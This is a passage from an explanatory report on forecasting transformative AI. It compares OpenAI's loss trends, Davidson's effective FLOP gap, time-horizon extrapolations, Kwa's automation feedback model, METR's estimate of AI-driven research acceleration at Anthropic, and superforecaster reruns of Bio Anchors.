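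gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model that arrived around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements it had saved up, and used hardware it already had for several larger runs in quick succession. The commenter doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

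The backlog explanation implies a smaller acceleration. At METR's steeper slope, the loss would have fallen by about 0.12 in the nine months to November 2026. Adding the slow decline of the previous two years and spreading the total over the whole period gives about 0.06 a year, which is almost three times the old slope rather than seven times.

Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out data. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and uncorrected figures would make progress in the early years look too slow.

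Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in reply, also falls over time. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he warns that it misses gains from reinforcement learning, and that developers can change the figure by altering the training setup or the test format. He also thinks a limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

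### How far the new slope moves the date

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76 in late 2026, it would reach 0.69 in spring 2027 at the new slope, early 2028 at the backlog rate of 0.06 a year, and early 2030 at the old slope. The target is a guess, and Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

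A forecaster has to convert the loss record into effective compute before using it in a forecast of TAI. The scaling law above does this, but nobody outside OpenAI knows its exponent or floor for this sample of code. The table uses three possible floors and an exponent of 0.15, which is roughly the value that Epoch AI's Direct Approach implies. It assumes the loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76 in about a year.

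The dates are for the earlier invented forecast, which has a gap of five orders of magnitude at the start of 2027. With total growth of 15x a year and no slowdown, the gap closes in early 2031. Only the gain beyond the old slope counts as new. In the "single jump" column, this gain reduces the gap once. In the "permanent" column, it also adds the same amount to each later year's growth.

| Assumed floor | Gain from 0.90 to 0.76 | Change in date, single jump | Change in date, permanent |
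|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6x | 0.6 years earlier | 1.9 years earlier |
| 0.5 | 18x | 0.9 years earlier | 2.5 years earlier |
| 0.6 | 66x | 1.4 years earlier | 3.0 years earlier |

The exponent matters as much as the floor. If it were 0.093, the value the MIT team measured for Transformers, the 18x in the middle row would be about 100x.

All these changes could also be too large. A forecast with physical compute growing 5x a year already includes large new training runs. If OpenAI's loss fell mainly because it carried out such runs, the 15x already includes the gain, and counting it again would wrongly bring the date forward. In that case the right change is close to zero, even though the bend in the loss curve is real.

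A single jump of up to about a year is therefore easier to defend than a permanent change in slope. The steep part of the curve covers nine months at one company, and there is a plausible explanation for several years of progress arriving together. The new slope could still last, especially if AI is now doing much of the research. Pachocki also thinks another burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

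The next few models should help decide between these readings. If the change is permanent, OpenAI's loss should be near 0.69 by the middle of 2027. If the backlog is exhausted, the loss should still be well above 0.70. OpenAI could also separate the effects of hardware and algorithms by training a model with its 2026 algorithms and the amount of compute it used in 2025, as in Davidson's example, and publishing the loss.

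## How effective compute translates into automated work

In Bio Anchors, the first training run that meets the compute requirement produces TAI, and smaller runs have no effect. Two later models, Davidson's and the AI Futures Model, let AI take over work gradually, so partly capable AI can speed up the research that leads to more capable AI. Both need a rule for how much work AI can do at a given level of effective compute. Davidson assumed one, while the AI Futures Model extrapolates one from METR's task time horizons.

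### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

In Davidson's central case, automating every cognitive task takes 10^36 FLOP of training compute. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between that figure and the compute needed to automate the easiest 20% of tasks. He set the gap at four orders of magnitude, so automating the easiest 20% takes 10^32 FLOP, and he assumed that automating the first 1% takes two orders of magnitude less than that.

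There is little evidence for these numbers. Davidson noted that systems trained by reinforcement learning seem to need several orders of magnitude more compute than language models of the same size. AlphaStar and GPT-1 each have just under 120 million parameters, but AlphaStar took about four orders of magnitude more compute to train. If the hardest jobs need that kind of training, the gap is wide. He also noted that AI's economic impact in 2023 was below $100 billion a year, which suggested to him that AI could not readily automate even 1% of tasks. Both observations fit a gap of four orders of magnitude, but also a gap of three or six.

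A critic who read the model's code found a stranger problem. Widening the gap also stretches the part of the scale below 20%, because the code calculates the compute needed for every other level of automation from the full requirement and the gap. It takes the seventh root of the gap, u, and divides the full requirement by u^4 to get the 50% level, by u^7 for 20%, by u^9.5 for 5% and by u^10.5 for the first task. The table applies this rule to Davidson's central values and to two revisions that leave the 20% level unchanged.

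| Share of tasks automated | Central case | Hardest tasks need 1,000x more | All tasks possible at the 20% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 | 10^32 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^32 |
| First task | 10^30 | 10^28.5 | 10^32 |

In the second case, the forecaster has learned only that the hardest tasks are harder than expected, yet the compute needed for the easiest 5% falls more than tenfold. AI then automates 6% of tasks about two and a half years sooner. The earlier date matters because Davidson assumed that investors "wake up" to AI at that point and start spending much more.

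In the last case, a trick lets AI do every task once it can do 20% of them. The wake-up comes three years later than in the central case, and full automation comes only a little over a year earlier. The critic then rewrote the code so that the early tasks kept a fixed relation to the 20% level. With that change, the wake-up came at the same time as in the central case, and full automation came 3.4 years earlier. The original interpolation rule, which nobody had estimated, had therefore delayed full automation by about two years.

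The same critic objected to Davidson's general lesson that, for a fixed difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI. This is true in the model because, if the requirement for full automation stays fixed and the gap widens, AI automates the first 20% of tasks sooner and so starts helping with research sooner. But whatever makes the gap wide in reality, such as the expense of fitting AI into existing work, could also make AI less helpful to researchers. The model treats the two as unrelated, so changing one setting at a time cannot show what happens when both change.

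### Extrapolating the time horizon

The AI Futures Model starts from a measured quantity, the length of task AI can complete. METR's older estimate was that this length doubled every seven months, or grew roughly 3x a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent rate at about 10x a year, after METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

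The trend is much better evidence than Davidson had for his gap, but the endpoint is no better supported than his gap was. When the model came out, the longest tasks in METR's collection took people about 16 hours. A requirement of a year or more lies far outside that data, so the forecasters have to imagine an extended benchmark that nobody has built. Kokotajlo originally required an 80% success rate on three-year tasks to count an AI as an Automated Coder. By April 2026 he had cut the task length to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project.

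If the time horizon doubles every four months, as he then assumed, that cut makes the forecast date about six months earlier. He had once said he could not choose between requiring a time horizon of a month and requiring one of a hundred years. At the same pace, those two horizons are reached 3.4 years apart, so even a very vague requirement is tolerable if growth is steady.

### Whether each doubling gets easier

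*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that AI's time horizon must eventually grow faster than a curve that doubles at fixed intervals. It reasons that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of any length, so its time horizon will be infinite, which such a curve never reaches. The model has a "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much more or less effective compute each doubling takes than the one before. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which METR published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa says this factor could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

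The arithmetic is easiest to see with calendar time in place of compute. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

The Project's earlier model, published in April 2025 with the scenario *AI 2027*, used this rule. It started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a first doubling that took 4.5 months. One forecaster thought a horizon of about six weeks would be enough for a "superhuman coder", while Lifland required a horizon of ten years. The table shows how long the model takes to reach each horizon, counting 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out any help from AI.

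| Each doubling takes | Six-week tasks | Ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| The same time | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 5.9 years | 14.0 years |

A small change in r moves the later date by more than a decade. The value of r also determines how much the requirement matters. Raising the requirement from six weeks to ten years adds eight months if doublings get easier and eight years if they get harder.

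titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, went through the code of the 2025 model and published a long critique. The forecasters had given about 40% probability to the version in which each doubling takes 10% less time. With r = 0.9 the formula adds up to 45 months even for infinitely many doublings, so the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029 whatever the starting point. Past that moment the equation returns imaginary numbers. titotal had looked into the curve after a Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds and found that the simulation still made mid-2026 the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

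titotal accepted that a curve can be useful up to a point and break down after it. The complaint was that the forecasters offered little reason for this curve in particular, and gave the 10% no range of uncertainty although it was among the most powerful numbers in the model. One of their reasons was that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. titotal showed that this makes recent progress look faster than it was, which is an argument for the opposite conclusion. Another was that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this for language models, which have far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from. Nor does the infinite horizon of some future AI say when the bend begins or how sharp it is.

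Lifland read the critique before it came out. He disagreed with titotal about method but accepted several points, dropped the argument about release dates, and gave the 10% figure a range in a revised version. The December 2025 model also lets users choose steady or even slowing growth. By August 2026 the forecasters described the problem much as titotal had. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about the bend in the horizon trend.

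They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which they prefer. Coding uplift is how much AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extrapolate that trend to the level of an Automated Coder. If an engineer works twice as fast with AI, the remainder is one. After two doublings it is four, and the engineer works five times as fast. The method still requires a guess about the endpoint, but it does extrapolate the quantity the model is about.

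### The feedback from AI to AI research

Kwa's response to the same weaknesses was to leave time horizons out. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and Kwa's has eight. It forecasts the share f of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, using two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

Effective compute is C × S, where C is physical compute and S is algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of human researchers, and f is the fraction of research tasks AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if f is 0.9, the same staff completes research ten times as fast. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute contribute.

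In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The number v sets how quickly automation increases with effective compute. As f rises, the research in the first equation speeds up, which raises S and, in turn, f.

New ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves, which counteracts this loop. The exponent β measures how quickly this happens, as in Whitfill and colleagues' equation. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, maintaining the same percentage growth takes 10^β times as much research, which is about twice as much if β is 0.3 and ten times as much if β is 1.

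| Input | Kwa's value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labor's share of research, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Researchers, L | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute, C | grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Kwa calls these "basically educated guesses" from other models and asking around. The median date at which AI can do 99% of the tasks is in 2032. In most runs of the simulation, research output has risen by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035.

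He then fixed each input in turn at different values and let the others vary. Only two moved the date much. Steeper diminishing returns (a higher β) delay it, although even a β of 0.9 gives a median of 2034. Slower automation (a higher 1/v) also delays it, pushing the median past 2036 once 1/v exceeds 3.6, the value at which going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute. Labor's share of research hardly matters, because automation multiplies labor while spending multiplies compute, and their product grows quickly with either weighting. Kwa uses only one path each for compute and staff, so the exercise shows little about how a slowdown in chips would affect the date.

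Kwa's input v serves the same purpose as Davidson's gap. Going from automating 20% of tasks to 99% takes 3.9 orders of magnitude of effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range and 10.9 at the slow end. Davidson's four orders of magnitude would be near the fast end, though his tasks cover all cognitive work and Kwa's cover only AI research. If effective compute grows 13x a year, as Kwa's inputs imply for early 2026, each extra order of magnitude takes about eleven months, before counting any speedup from AI.

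Kwa deliberately made the model conservative. In it, AI never automates everything, tasks that AI can do never substitute for those it cannot, and software progress cannot accelerate itself without limit. The third limit follows from the parameter ranges. When f is close to 1, labor's speed-up grows in proportion to S^v, and with staff and compute held fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(αv − β). Growth therefore speeds up only if αv is larger than β. The largest αv Kwa allows is 0.35 × 0.67, or about 0.23, which is below his smallest β of 0.3, so none of his runs can produce a software-only singularity. The AI Futures Model allows one through AI's "research taste", its skill in choosing and interpreting experiments.

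Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. This is a bit strong for a model he built in about 15 hours and could not check against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The exercise does establish that measuring v and β would improve the forecast, and in 2026 several companies released data relevant to these parameters.

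### The evidence from Anthropic

The most important study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

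Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or near 3. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and the newest models score close to the maximum on many of them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Outsiders also cannot examine the reasons for the 80%.

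Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from a doubling of overall progress and estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Training compute is growing no faster than it was, so algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. The estimate depends on how fast algorithms were improving before. If physical compute grows 5x a year, algorithms that used to gain 10x a year must now gain 2.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms that used to gain 3x a year must gain 3.5 times as fast.

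Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, labor has to speed up by the square of the gain, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner (the effect of β), so by now the speed-up has to be even larger. She settles on about 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

Kwa's lower values for labor's share are inconsistent with METR's view of how much AI has contributed. With a share of 0.35, labor must speed up 17-fold for algorithms to improve 2.7 times as fast. With a share of 0.12, it must speed up almost 4,000-fold. Either labor's share is higher than these values or AI has contributed less than METR thinks.

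A tenfold speed-up also changes the other inputs, since it means AI does 90% of the work, compared with the 25% to 50% Kwa assumed for January. For AI's share to rise that much in ten months, even with effective compute growing twice as fast as before, 1/v would have to be between about 1.3 and 1.9, at or beyond the fast end of his range. If the pace then stayed constant, AI's share would reach 99% in the second half of 2027, about five years before his median.

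At the low end of METR's range, almost none of this happens. If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the difference, AI has raised the pace by a factor of 1.24. If algorithms used to improve 10x a year, Cotra's method then gives a labor speed-up of about 2x, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. AI would be doing half the work, which is within Kwa's range for January. METR's reported uncertainty covers both a five-year change in his forecast and almost no change.

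Two other pieces of evidence help a little in choosing between these. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, he estimates that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. This holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier figure from the company. Taken literally, that figure implies that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for employees who do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The essay judges this very unlikely, so self-reports of 12x deserve at least as much suspicion.

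### One jump or a feedback loop

The acceleration that METR measured begins in October 2025, about when Anthropic made the one-time jump that nostalgebraist tentatively attributes to reinforcement learning. This timing makes it harder to support the claim that AI caused the acceleration. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration at first. Its 80% figure refers to what keeps progress fast now.

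The public data do not settle this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that one can make a case from released models alone for a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, but including them only raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to about 1.9x, which is modest support for his conclusion.

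The two readings give different dates for the hypothetical forecast, which has a gap of five orders of magnitude at the start of 2027. If effective compute grows 15x a year, the gap closes in early 2031. If the pace has doubled once and stays there, the gap closes in early 2029. If it has doubled and keeps doubling every year, the gap closes in spring 2028. Most of the change comes from the first doubling, which is common to both readings, provided it lasts and the other developers share it.

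*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the questions in a similar way. Davidson is now much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. More capable models have supplied much more research labor than he expected. That labor has roughly doubled the pace of progress without running short of compute for experiments. This refutes the strictest views about bottlenecks, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. If reinforcement learning explains part of the acceleration, research was more productive than he thought, which would be evidence for weaker diminishing returns. He adds that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to revise at least one of these estimates upward.

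OpenAI's figures are more direct evidence about v. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks the company's agents completed without help, among those handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On Kwa's S-shaped curve, that rise gives a 1/v of about 1.4 if effective compute grew 13x a year, and about 2.9 if it grew twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Both values are within or very near his range, and neither is near its slow end. The comparison is rough because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may choose differently as the agents improve. Success also varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models, and in a model where people do whatever AI cannot, the areas where AI is weakest limit overall progress.

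Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If AI handles the other 12% alone, Kwa's formula gives a labor speed-up of only 1.14x, which would hardly show in a capability index. The model would therefore predict the lab's result, because people are still involved in most of the work. The share of AI-written code should not be read as a measure of automation. However, in an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

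### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast four times since *AI 2027*. The two largest changes came from the same input, which is how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate it.

| Update | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later | Smaller assumed speed-up from AI before full automation |
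| April 2026 | Automated Coder about 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The forecasters write that their December 2025 dates moved more because of changes to the model than because of new evidence. They had rebuilt the part that covers how much AI helps with research, and their estimate of that help in the early stages came out much lower. Nobody had measured that help, so the revision replaced one judgment with another, though the new one came from a more careful model.

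In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, because METR had revised its method and measured several new models. Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Two months earlier, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

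The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), concerns a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would choose its automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. Now they all expect it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They convert METR's findings into a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026.

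Simple extrapolation gives July or September 2027 from the recent growth in research taste, late 2027 from the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated, and mid-2028 from the speed-up that its staff report. Keeping the existing model but discarding every run that did not match the 1.7x gives a median of February 2027. Adding the condition that AI's effect was only 1.2x in May makes the dates later, because it rules out many of the runs in which automation grows fastest.

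These methods agree fairly well, but they draw on overlapping evidence from a single company, and the filtered model depends entirely on the 1.7x. If AI's real contribution is 1.24x, the low end of METR's range, it falls within the 1.15x to 1.3x that, according to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. Filtering on 1.24x would keep far more ordinary runs. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about which of the model's assumptions were wrong. Until they can, the filtered median shows only what METR's estimate implies within a model that assigned such an estimate a very low probability.

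## What happened when other inputs were put into the same models

The AI Futures Project rebuilt its model while revising the inputs, so the changes in its forecast dates can't be attributed to the inputs alone. Several people have rerun Bio Anchors and Davidson's model with new inputs and the same equations, which better isolates the effect of the inputs.

### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity's survival. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Three of the questions were about the price of computing, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training image-recognition networks compared with AlexNet. Just over thirty superforecasters answered each of these. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological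 anchors inputs*, Hadshar converted the answers into five of Cotra's inputs and left the rest of Bio Anchors unchanged, including the distribution for the compute requirement.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters' median | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 3.6 × 10^17 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
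| Cost of the most expensive run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Chance of enough compute for TAI by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median year | about 2052 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

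The superforecasters' starting values are for 2024, and the 2.5 years for Cotra's spending is a little longer than the two years in her report. The aggressive column combines the superforecasters' 5th percentile for chip prices with their 95th percentiles for spending and algorithms, and the conservative column does the reverse. Hadshar treats the two columns as a 90% interval, but the true interval should be narrower, since all three quantities would have to be extreme in the same direction. Even the superforecasters' aggressive inputs give a lower chance of TAI by 2050 than Cotra's. The experts' median inputs give results close to the superforecasters', but their aggressive inputs give 51% by 2050, slightly above Cotra's.

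Most of the difference comes from the two growth rates for physical compute, especially the one for spending. With Cotra's inputs, the largest run in 2050 costs about $500 billion, her cap of 1% of GDP. With the superforecasters' inputs, it costs less than $300 million, and each dollar buys about one-eighth as much computation. The largest run therefore uses about 16,000 times less compute. This lowers the chance of TAI by 2050 only from 46% to 20%, because the distribution for the compute TAI requires spans 26 orders of magnitude.

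In a simplified calculation, Cotra's inputs produce about 4 × 10^35 FLOP of effective compute in 2052, her median year, if algorithms have by then reached the medium-horizon anchor's limit of a 1,000-fold gain. The table shows when the calculation reaches the same amount with each change to her inputs.

| Inputs taken from the superforecasters | Year |
|---|---|
| None | 2052 |
| Algorithms only | 2052 |
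| Chip prices only | 2064 |
| Spending only | 2073 |
| All of them | 2091 |

The last date differs from Hadshar's by one year. The aggressive inputs give 2066 here and 2065 in the full model, so the simplification changes the results little. Faster algorithmic progress has no effect here because algorithms already reach the limit before 2052. Hadshar similarly found that slowing the superforecasters' rate of algorithmic progress, in case progress is slower on TAI than on image recognition, hardly changed the full model's output.

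By 2023, two of the predictions for 2024 were already wrong. Epoch AI estimated that the best price then available was 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, nearly three times the superforecasters' aggressive figure. The most expensive training run had also cost more than the $35 million they expected. They had made both predictions two years after Cotra's report, and for an earlier date than hers.

Some of the error in the price forecasts came from carelessness. According to one team's summary, quoted by Hadshar, five of its eight forecasters used faulty data, and many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. They predicted future prices higher than those already available. Some of the gap with Cotra's later estimate arises because the forecasting question was about retail prices, while large companies pay a half to a third as much.

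The reasons for expecting low spending were more carefully thought out. Training costs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years. Large technology companies were cutting budgets, training text looked scarce, and some forecasters thought that cheaper chips and better algorithms would make bigger budgets unnecessary. Their starting cost and doubling time imply that the most expensive training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million. Epoch AI later estimated that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million.

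If the starting point is corrected to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and the largest run then grows at the superforecasters' rates, the simplified calculation still gives 2079. Most of the delay comes from assuming that spending grows 9% a year for decades, whereas in recent years it has grown 3.5x a year.

The superforecasters themselves thought TAI was much less likely than the rerun implies. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median chance of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. The survey defined TAI as world output exceeding its previous record by more than 15% in a single year, while the model calculates only whether someone could afford the training run. Much of the disagreement must therefore be about the requirement, which Hadshar left unchanged, or about whether affordable compute would lead to such growth at all. The survey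 answers are also not very consistent, since the superforecasters gave the same growth a 3% chance by 2100, which cannot be lower than the chance by 2070.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

In August 2022, while the tournament was still running, Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from about 15% to 35%.

She thought the most important change was to the target. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research work would be enough, since the resulting systems could then help automate the rest of science. If people would need ten years to get between these stages, AI that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. Some of the ten-year shift therefore comes from forecasting an earlier and easier event.

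The easier target also lowered her estimate of the compute required. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. Long training horizons also seemed less necessary, because she now thought the first transformative models would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. A model that writes code gets quick feedback and works on problems close to those it trained on. She gave more weight to short horizons and added a separate anchor for a scaled-up version of the GPT models. She had seen little new evidence that training a model to learn efficiently takes less compute than she had thought.

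Her correction to hardware prices was more straightforward, and Hadshar quotes three reasons for it. The 2020 estimate used a chip that Nvidia was about to replace with a new one that was two or three times better per dollar. It also used ordinary rental prices, when big companies paid only a half to a third as much. It assumed that chips ran at a third of their full speed during training, and developers had since reached about half. Multiplying the middle values gives 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4, and she raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

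This correction alone would move the date in the simplified calculation from 2052 to 2046. But she had also become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025. Also using her more cautious figure of $300 million makes the date 2048. Her original forecast of physical compute for 2025 was close partly because she had overestimated both prices and spending. At the corrected price, a $1 billion run would have performed almost eight times as much computation as Grok 4's.

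She also changed one input in a way that pushed the forecast later. Newer scaling laws implied that a model of a given size should train on more data than she had assumed, and since she sets the model's size by comparison with the brain, more data means more compute. A commenter objected that discovering a better way to train could only bring TAI closer, because developers can still use the old method. The new laws raise the compute requirement if TAI needs a certain number of parameters trained in the best way, but lower it if TAI needs a certain level of performance. The second assumption seems more natural, since nobody needs a model of a particular size for its own sake.

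Few of the changes were responses to new measurements. Cotra said they came largely "from thinking about things more and talking about them with people". In a 2023 passage reproduced on the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra*, Alexander wrote that Davidson's framework was one influence. Cotra's 2040 and Davidson's 2043 should therefore not count as two independent forecasts.

Commenters also questioned the new forecast's sharp drop after 2040, from a 3.75% chance of TAI in each year from 2036 to 2040 to 1% in each of the following ten years. Cotra replied that a spending boom would be hard to sustain if it had not produced TAI by the 2040s, so the yearly chance should eventually fall. One commenter agreed but said that nobody could be sure the slowdown would come right around 2040, and that allowing for this uncertainty would make the drop more gradual.

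### Davidson's model with measured growth

The most informative rerun is a 2025 update of Davidson's model, because it changed two inputs separately and then together. With its original settings, the interactive version of the model predicts that AI will be able to automate the whole economy in about 2040, a little earlier than the median in Davidson's report.

| Change to the inputs | Full automation |
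|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The original settings made effective compute grow about 2.5x a year. The update used Epoch AI's measurements, which imply about 12x. Part of this growth comes from algorithmic efficiency, which users can't set directly because the model calculates it from the resources that go into research. Each doubling of those resources produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. The update kept that ratio and matched the measured efficiency growth of about 3x a year by assuming that research inputs grow very fast, at 2.4x a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

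The second change lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. It began with an estimate of the effective compute behind the best systems of late 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and adjusting for algorithmic progress of 3x a year since 2022 raises this to about 5 × 10^26 in the model's units. OpenAI's o1 was estimated at roughly 10^27, using the price OpenAI charged for it as a proxy for its unknown size.

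The next step was a guess that such systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. The update describes this figure as hard to ground in data. Its best evidence was a METR test of research engineering, in which the leading models did about as well as people who worked for four hours. On Davidson's curve, six orders of magnitude separate 1% from full automation, so about 5.3 remain from 2.5%. That puts full automation at 10^27 × 10^5.3, or about 2 × 10^32.

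The guess of 2.5% matters fairly little. If the true share was 1%, the requirement is about 10^33, and if it was 10%, about 3 × 10^31. With growth of 12x a year, that difference amounts to less than a year and a half.

The update is less well supported when it shifts Davidson's whole curve downward. In his central case, even the first task takes 10^30 FLOP, so systems trained with a thousandth of that compute should have automated nothing. If they did automate 2.5% of research, at least one of the original settings was wrong, but the requirement for full automation could still be right. The easy tasks could take less compute than Davidson thought, and the hard ones as much as he thought. Full automation would then still take 10^36 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude more than automating 2.5%. The observation fits either a shift of the whole curve or a change to the easy tasks alone. The table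 puts these two readings about six years apart, though the gap would be somewhat smaller if early automation speeds up research.

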